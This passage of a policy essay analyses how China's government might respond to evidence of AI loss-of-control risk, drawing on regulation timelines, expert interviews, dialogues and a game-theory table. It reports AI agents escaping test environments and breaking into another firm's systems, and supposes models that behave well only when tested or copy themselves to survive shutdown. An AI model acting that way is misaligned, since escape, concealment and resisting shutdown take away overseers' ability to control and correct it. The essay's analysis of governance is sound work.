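The courts have given developers a modest reason to be careful. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, notes that, according to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. That could reward companies that test thoroughly, but it could also discourage testing if a court would treat a bad result in a company's files as proof that it knew of the risk.

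### Two readings of the record

These cases could mean that Beijing moves quickly on political content and cyber risk but slowly on loss of control. They could also mean that it would act on loss of control too, but has not yet seen evidence it trusts. The table adds one signal to those above, the escapes of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment.

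| Signal | Response | Delay | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Draft rules, then binding rules | 132 days, then 222 | 3 |
| First official warning about OpenClaw, February 2026 | Notices to state offices and banks | About 5 weeks | 3, for state bodies only |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Draft export controls | 192 days | 3, if adopted |
| Escapes, July and August 2026 | A passage in TC260's framework | About 2 months | 2 |
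| American calls to slow down, September 2026 | Refusal | Days | None |

At a glance, the table supports the first reading. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese authorities have treated model safety above all as a matter of regime security. They are arguing for American leadership, but other evidence supports their claim. After 2023 the CAC did not rush to write more binding AI rules and worked through TC260's guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. When binding rules on a new kind of AI did come, they covered AI companions and banned virtual partners for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes those rules and a 90-page TC260 report on agents, which identifies 11 threats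 and concentrates on near-term ones such as data leaks.

The aftermath of Kimi K3's escape is some evidence against the view that Beijing is quietly worried about loss of control. Kimi K3 was a Chinese model, so the escape was not just an American problem. Yet Moonshot, its developer, released the successor within about three months and then published the successor's weights. The change Moonshot announced concerned hacking. This may make escapes harder, since a model needs some hacking skill to break out, but nobody presented it as a response to the escape.

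The second reading explains the difference between cyber risk and loss of control well. Chinese engineers could check the software flaws that Mythos found without trusting Anthropic, and they soon had a Chinese model that could do similar work. An escape from a test environment is harder to interpret. Sceptics can say that the testers contained the model poorly or told it to do whatever it took, and only people with the test records, who were British in Kimi K3's case, can answer them.

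But TC260 has accepted reports of such escapes as true, which weakens the second reading. Its engineers rank far below the Standing Committee, and issuing guidance commits the government to little, so the leaders may want more proof than TC260 did. That possibility makes the reading hard to refute, because one can always say that the real decision-maker is not yet convinced.

By December 5, 2026, about four months after Kimi K3's escape, Beijing had not published draft rules on runaway models. The CAC took 132 days to produce a draft after ChatGPT, and the ministries took 192 after Mythos. At the same pace, a draft on runaway models would appear between mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027, so we can infer little from the lack of one so far. More than two years have passed without a binding rule since TC260 first warned of loss of control in September 2024, but the warnings were mostly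 theoretical then.

Cost could also explain the pattern without either reading. Beijing acted quickly when the measure was cheap for China's AI industry, softened the 2023 rules where they were expensive, and refused the slowdown, which would have cost the most. But cost doesn't explain why the CAC doesn't require companies to test for loss of control before registering a model, since testing would cost little compared with training. The strongest point for the first reading is that the state demands tests for forbidden political content but not for loss of control, although officials could reply that only the political tests work so far.

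### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be a report from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory that a leading Chinese model had evaded its controls, with the result replicated by other Chinese experts. If trust was the obstacle, a draft rule should follow at about the pace of 2023, but if the subject gets little priority, the finding would probably lead to another guide. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

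To use invented numbers, someone might think the two readings equally likely and put the chance of a draft rule within six months of such a finding at 60% if trust was the obstacle and 15% if priority was. If a draft appears in that time, the probability that trust was the obstacle rises from 50% to 80%. If none appears, the probability that priority was the obstacle rises only to 68%, because drafts can be late for many reasons.

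A second test is how Chinese officials respond to reports made through the incident channel. If an American company reports that a model has escaped and they ask for the records so that their own experts can reproduce the escape, they are treating the problem as one of proof. If they follow up reports of hacking but don't answer reports of disobedient models, that supports the first reading. If the CAC adds a test for loss of control to its registration rules without any new Chinese finding, that counts against both readings.

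Any of this could happen in secret, as China's preparations for a pandemic did in January 2020. Outsiders would then have to watch the companies for signs of it. Chinese developers compete to publish their model weights quickly, so if several postponed a release in the same month without giving a reason, an order from Beijing would be a likely explanation.

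## What specialists forecast, and how they know

Beijing's conduct so far could mean that its leaders give loss of control a low priority, or that they have not yet seen evidence they trust. People who regularly talk to Chinese officials and researchers might know which is closer to the truth, but most of them have been answering slightly different questions, such as whether China would join a slowdown or whether it cares about AI safety at all. They seldom give probabilities or dates, and readers often have to infer what they would expect after strong evidence of catastrophic risk.

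### Asking the experts

In September 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI to examine an argument he kept hearing, that America should slow down but can't because China won't. Many of the people who made this argument to him had first said they were not China experts. Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) prints the parts of the experts' answers he found most interesting, and this selection probably favours bold statements over "nobody knows". The experts include Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who all work for American organisations.

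These experts are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that groups inside China had raised safety concerns and gained some traction with the leadership. He also co-wrote Carnegie's November article on the slowdown and translated the Xi speech that other visitors to China quote. An error in his judgment would therefore carry over into much of the English-language discussion.

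That November article relies partly on private conversations. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report that some influential members of China's AI policy community are increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response, but that the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea. They don't name the worried members or say how many there are, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them advises the Standing Committee.

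Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and promised not to identify anyone he met. He paid for the trip himself, apart from about half a dozen meals. Anthropic sponsored the episode in which he described the trip. The company is asking for tighter chip controls on China, and Labenz's main conclusion, that China does care about AI safety, is not the one that would most help its case. Company staff in China told him they got on well with their regulators, but he wasn't sure they would have told a foreigner anything else.

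Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the debate in China is quiet because of control, and that outsiders should not mistake the quiet for consent. Guarded speech can hide alarm about AI as easily as resentment. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and that they didn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario, because it was "too political". The professor seemed sincerely puzzled that Americans did such things. Perhaps Chinese researchers worry less, or perhaps they have learned not to voice some of their worries.

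### In the room

Unofficial dialogues allow more candour than interviews, at least in principle. Three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing from April 22, 2026, to talk about loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly, a former White House official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, brought a method that intelligence agencies use to spot early signs of a crisis. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, made a philosophical case for restraint, drawing on Confucian thought. They spoke at two conferences and separately met researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured talks.

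Beall gave a less diplomatic account in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column for the conservative American website Townhall. Every Chinese counterpart he met listed American policies, down to the sponsors of particular bills. They all complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power abroad, and then about blacklists of companies. After that, they asked to talk less about competition and more about managing risk. When Beall remarked that Washington and Moscow had taken over a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, someone replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

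Beall took the complaints as proof that American pressure was working. They may also show that his hosts had agreed beforehand what to say, in which case he learned little more from many conversations than he would have from one. Still, he came away believing that many of the officials understood the shared threat. Because he had arrived sceptical of broad cooperation, his report is stronger evidence than the same report from a lifelong advocate of dialogue.

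A regular participant in other dialogues writes in Geopolitechs that the Chinese and American sides mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese side mostly wants to discuss chip restrictions, registration, content rules and copyright. The Americans want to discuss models that deceive people or escape control, and some have proposed building a "killing switch" into frontier systems in both countries. Some Chinese participants ask why America, if it is so frightened, doesn't regulate its own companies first. Others think Washington offers guardrails when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when the lead is large.

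The choice of participants limits what such meetings can reveal. The Chinese participants are people whose institutions let them meet foreigners, and many presumably speak good English. People who attend year after year also have reason to believe the meetings are useful. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) adds that the technical experts who could align the two countries' standards are often absent.

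Official negotiations are rarer but harder to stage for show. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, recalls that it took over a year to get China to agree to a single sentence, in 2024, on human control of nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he blames the delay on China's ingrained scepticism of American proposals to reduce risk and its reluctance to be seen breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere. The proposal asked almost nothing of Chinese AI developers, yet it was held up for reasons that had little to do with AI. However, nobody in those talks had alarming new evidence of AI risk.

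### Surveys and simulated crises

Surveys play little part in these forecasts. The economics writer Noah Smith relies on one in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). In that survey, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was phrased, and the average was between 15 and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. The survey wasn't about China, so it cannot show how worried Chinese researchers are, let alone officials.

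A survey of Chinese researchers would need careful wording. Respondents asked about *anquan* risks, for example, could answer about hackers, forbidden content or runaway systems. They would also have to believe that nobody could trace criticism of national policy back to them.

Explanations of Chinese public opinion tend to be historical or cultural. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* traces popular enthusiasm for AI to the memory of how slowly China industrialised in the nineteenth century and what foreign powers then did to it. This is plausible, but people can welcome a technology and still turn against it after an accident. Public opinion also matters to the leaders mainly when it threatens unrest. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing about Chinese AI safety in the Financial Times in November 2026, said that when Baidu introduced driverless taxis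 in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention.

Publications are a rough substitute for a survey of researchers. Concordia AI's database shows Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. The Chinese papers cover deception, self-copying and models that behave differently when tested. They show that China has people who could check an alarming result from abroad, but not how likely those researchers think a catastrophe is.

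The forecasts also hardly draw on simulated crises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies while the organisers feed them bad news. When Americans play the Standing Committee, the outcome mostly reflects their own assumptions about it. Retired Chinese officials would know more, but they might cautiously follow the official line. An exercise would be better suited to narrower questions, such as how many hours an American report of an escaped model takes to reach a Chinese engineer who can interpret it. The new incident channel between the two governments would be an obvious thing to rehearse.

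### Pulling the plug

People in Silicon Valley worry about an AI that nobody can stop. Lily Kuo, reporting from Beijing for the New York Times, wrote that China's response could simply be to "pull the plug", black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Her article, republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), attributes China's relative calm partly to faith in strict government control.

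Labenz makes the fullest case for this belief, and so for the forecast of fast and forceful action. People he met thought the government could always "put the genie back in the bottle", even after a company had released a dangerous model with open weights. Officials would tell cloud companies to stop running the model and would have it removed from Chinese websites. The largest models need expensive hardware, so anyone who kept running one as a business would use enough electricity to be noticed. China has practice at watching for that because it banned cryptocurrency. A few people might still run a copy for themselves.

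He also points to how the government has treated Chinese companies. In 2023, by his account, it stopped many of them from launching chatbots for about six months while it wrote standards. It sidelined Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, after Ma criticised financial regulators, and it abruptly shut down much of the private tutoring industry. Labenz doesn't know what would happen if agents from a Chinese company broke into other firms' systems for days, as OpenAI's did. He guesses that the CAC would handle it, unless the leaders had lost confidence in it, and that the company would suffer more than OpenAI has.

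Labenz himself raises the best objection. The state could not control copies of an open-weight model abroad, and a pathogen designed with one could still spread to China.

Being able to shut down an AI system also helps only if somebody knows when to do it, and a model that behaves well whenever it is tested gives no reason to. How much disruption a shutdown causes depends on where the system is running. Closing one data centre would cause little. If agents had spread through thousands of ordinary computers, stopping them might require a blackout that also stops payments, deliveries and access to hospital records. Inspectors might not even know which system to look for, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

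The belief that the state could shut down a dangerous system has some basis. Turning off the computers would work for most failures of today's systems, and the Chinese state could probably do it faster than any other. But leaders who are confident they can stop a system later have less reason to restrain it now. Their confidence therefore suggests that a late response is more likely than an early one, though it might be overwhelming when it came. A Chinese experiment in which a model survived an ordered shutdown by copying itself elsewhere would probably unsettle them more than any argument about superintelligence.

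The same powers would help officials hide an accident. People in Beijing told Labenz that a small plane had hit a building in the city and that censors had removed every trace of it from the Chinese internet. They were annoyed that they needed foreign media to read about it, but thought the government might be right to prevent panic. The strongest support for the forecast that officials would conceal an accident and then overreact is still Angela Zhang's account of how Chinese technology regulation alternates between neglect and harsh crackdowns. Sacks adds a small recent example of overreaction by companies. In response to new rules on AI companions, some removed their AI agents from app stores altogether to be sure of complying.

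However, AI companies seem to be in much closer contact with their regulator than Henan's blood stations were. Labenz heard that the companies spoke to officials at least weekly and sometimes daily. Frequent contact would make it harder to hide an accident from the CAC, but it would do less to stop the CAC from hiding the accident from everyone else, especially if its own staff had approved the model.

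### Whose warning would they believe?

Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. In the nineteenth century stronger powers forced China to sign what it calls the unequal treaties, and officials today are wary of any deal that could slow China down or keep it in second place. Beijing might therefore treat an American warning about AI as a foreign manoeuvre, because such warnings usually come from the stronger side and end in a proposal for restraint.

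But Zhao is describing distrust of agreements, which need not extend to the warning itself. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 allow a rough comparison between warnings made with and without criticism of China. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage of this in mainstream Chinese media but no official statements. The denunciations began after Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, which combined the same idea with criticism of the Communist Party and a call for tighter export controls. State media focused overwhelmingly on what Amodei had said about China. His essay was also much more prominent than the earlier statements, so it might have drawn a reply even without those remarks, but probably a milder one.

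Western warnings reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that the essays it followed are freely accessible in China and covered by big technology and finance outlets, and that the coverage is not systematically political. According to Labenz, one large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read the American debate on AI safety every day and report on it. The officials who would judge a foreign test result might therefore already know the background.

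Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every incident into a long-running story about the approach of human-level AI, while China evaluates new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He meant this partly as praise, but the Chinese approach could delay a response. Someone who doesn't connect incidents to that story may treat each escape from a test environment as a separate software fault to repair.

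Smith wants to make China "properly scared", which assumes that foreigners can frighten Beijing. An open American campaign to do so would confirm what Beijing's sceptics already suspect. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University expects less from persuasion of any kind. He told The Economist that historical evidence suggests real momentum comes only "after a tragic accident", citing the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. Sacks similarly says that new rules in China often follow incidents at home, because the Party has to show that it responds to public demands.

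On this view, a foreign or Chinese test result would change little until something went badly wrong. This may be too pessimistic about results that Chinese experts can reproduce. Sacks herself mentions a September report, linked to the CAC, that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI and recommends testing systems before deployment. This is only a recommendation, but it was made without a disaster in China to prompt it.

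The reputation of whoever presents the evidence matters too. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's claims about China to religious dogma, asserted with a confidence that the facts don't support. Chinese officials who read this could reasonably ask whether the company's other claims are also overconfident. Thorbecke proposes letting American and Chinese companies and researchers share safety information directly. A Chinese laboratory that had received the raw records could then vouch for a finding, so Anthropic's opinion of the Communist Party would matter much less.

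### Rivalry against fear

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, is the most prominent person to forecast that China will keep racing whatever happens. "We can't pause," he said on September 8, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which reported the remark, thought no one knew how either government would respond to a proposal to slow down. Bessent was also defending his own government's choice, and the claim is most useful to people who don't want to pause.

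Chorzempa gives a better reason to expect acceleration. He thinks Chinese companies are more committed to human-level and self-improving AI than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for this view. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name human-level AI as a goal. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use the results. A company that thinks this way might take an American warning as a sign that a solution was a year or so away, and keep building.

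National memory also discourages a halt. A saying that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten", still shapes how Chinese policymakers talk about development, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. An adviser who recommended a halt would have to argue against a saying that most people in the room learned at school.

Sheehan replies that China's leaders don't see AI as a single prize. Xi wants AI to improve factories, research and many other things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) similarly argues that talk of a race obscures the differences between the two countries' goals. Sheehan agrees that the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better by holding back. But he doubts the popular American idea that the first country to build superintelligence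 would gain a permanent and decisive advantage, and says nuclear experts have trouble believing it.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this disagreement matters so much. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost China 100 points, and that its probability is 20% if both countries race, 12% if only one does and 4% if neither does. Falling behind the other country costs 15 points, and getting ahead is worth 15. China's expected results are then:

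| | United States races | United States slows down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China races | −20 | +3 |
| China slows down | −27 | −4 |

Racing is better for China whatever the United States does, yet China would prefer both countries slowing down (−4) to both racing (−20), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If new evidence tripled all three probabilities, to 60%, 36% and 12%, the dilemma would disappear, because slowing down would be better for China whatever the United States did. If the United States raced, China would get −51 by slowing down rather than −60 by racing, and if the United States slowed down, China would get −12 rather than −21.

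Stopping alone makes sense for China only if its own restraint reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by more than the harm of falling behind. In the first case restraint removes 8 percentage points of risk, worth 8 points, and in the second it removes 24. If falling behind meant "game over", as Bessent has said of America, it would be as bad as the catastrophe itself, and no evidence could justify stopping alone. Strong enough evidence could justify it if Sheehan is right that China's leaders don't see falling behind that way.

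Where the danger arises also matters. Fear of a Chinese model would give China a reason to act at home. Halting Chinese laboratories does little about a runaway American model, however, so fear of one would give China a good reason to bargain but no reason to stop alone.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a bargain is possible on two conditions. The terms must not keep China permanently in second place, which he says Beijing will never accept, and Washington must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Beall would agree about the pressure. The history Zhao describes suggests that the threat could ruin the offer, since Chinese officials use "unequal treaty" to mean something close to a treaty signed under duress. Chinese experts who met the Union of Concerned Scientists in Tokyo gave it the impression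 that China was making progress in AI after American restrictions, as it had with earlier technologies.

Several prominent Chinese figures favour a bargain, or at least talks about one. At an event in the US Capitol in April, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. AI Safety in China reported that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, and that China's ambassador in Washington spoke of checking the brakes before setting off. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

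Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks such concern is performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". This fits what people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks told The Economist, which is that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip controls. But a government can be worried about a risk and still use it as leverage, and in 2024 Chinese officials had far less evidence of danger than they have now. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) notes that neither side had agreed to slow anything down when Xi left Washington that September. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. So Beijing's attitude to a mutual slowdown remains untested.

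A pact to slow down together might not need much trust. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on measures to slow down that each could verify. In the example above, neither side could then race while the other slowed down, so China would have to choose between −20 and −4. The hard part is verification, because promises would be difficult to check without inspections, and Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogues regard inspections that would open up a model's code and training data as a red line, according to Geopolitechs. Counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use would reveal less about the models, but may be as much as either government would allow.
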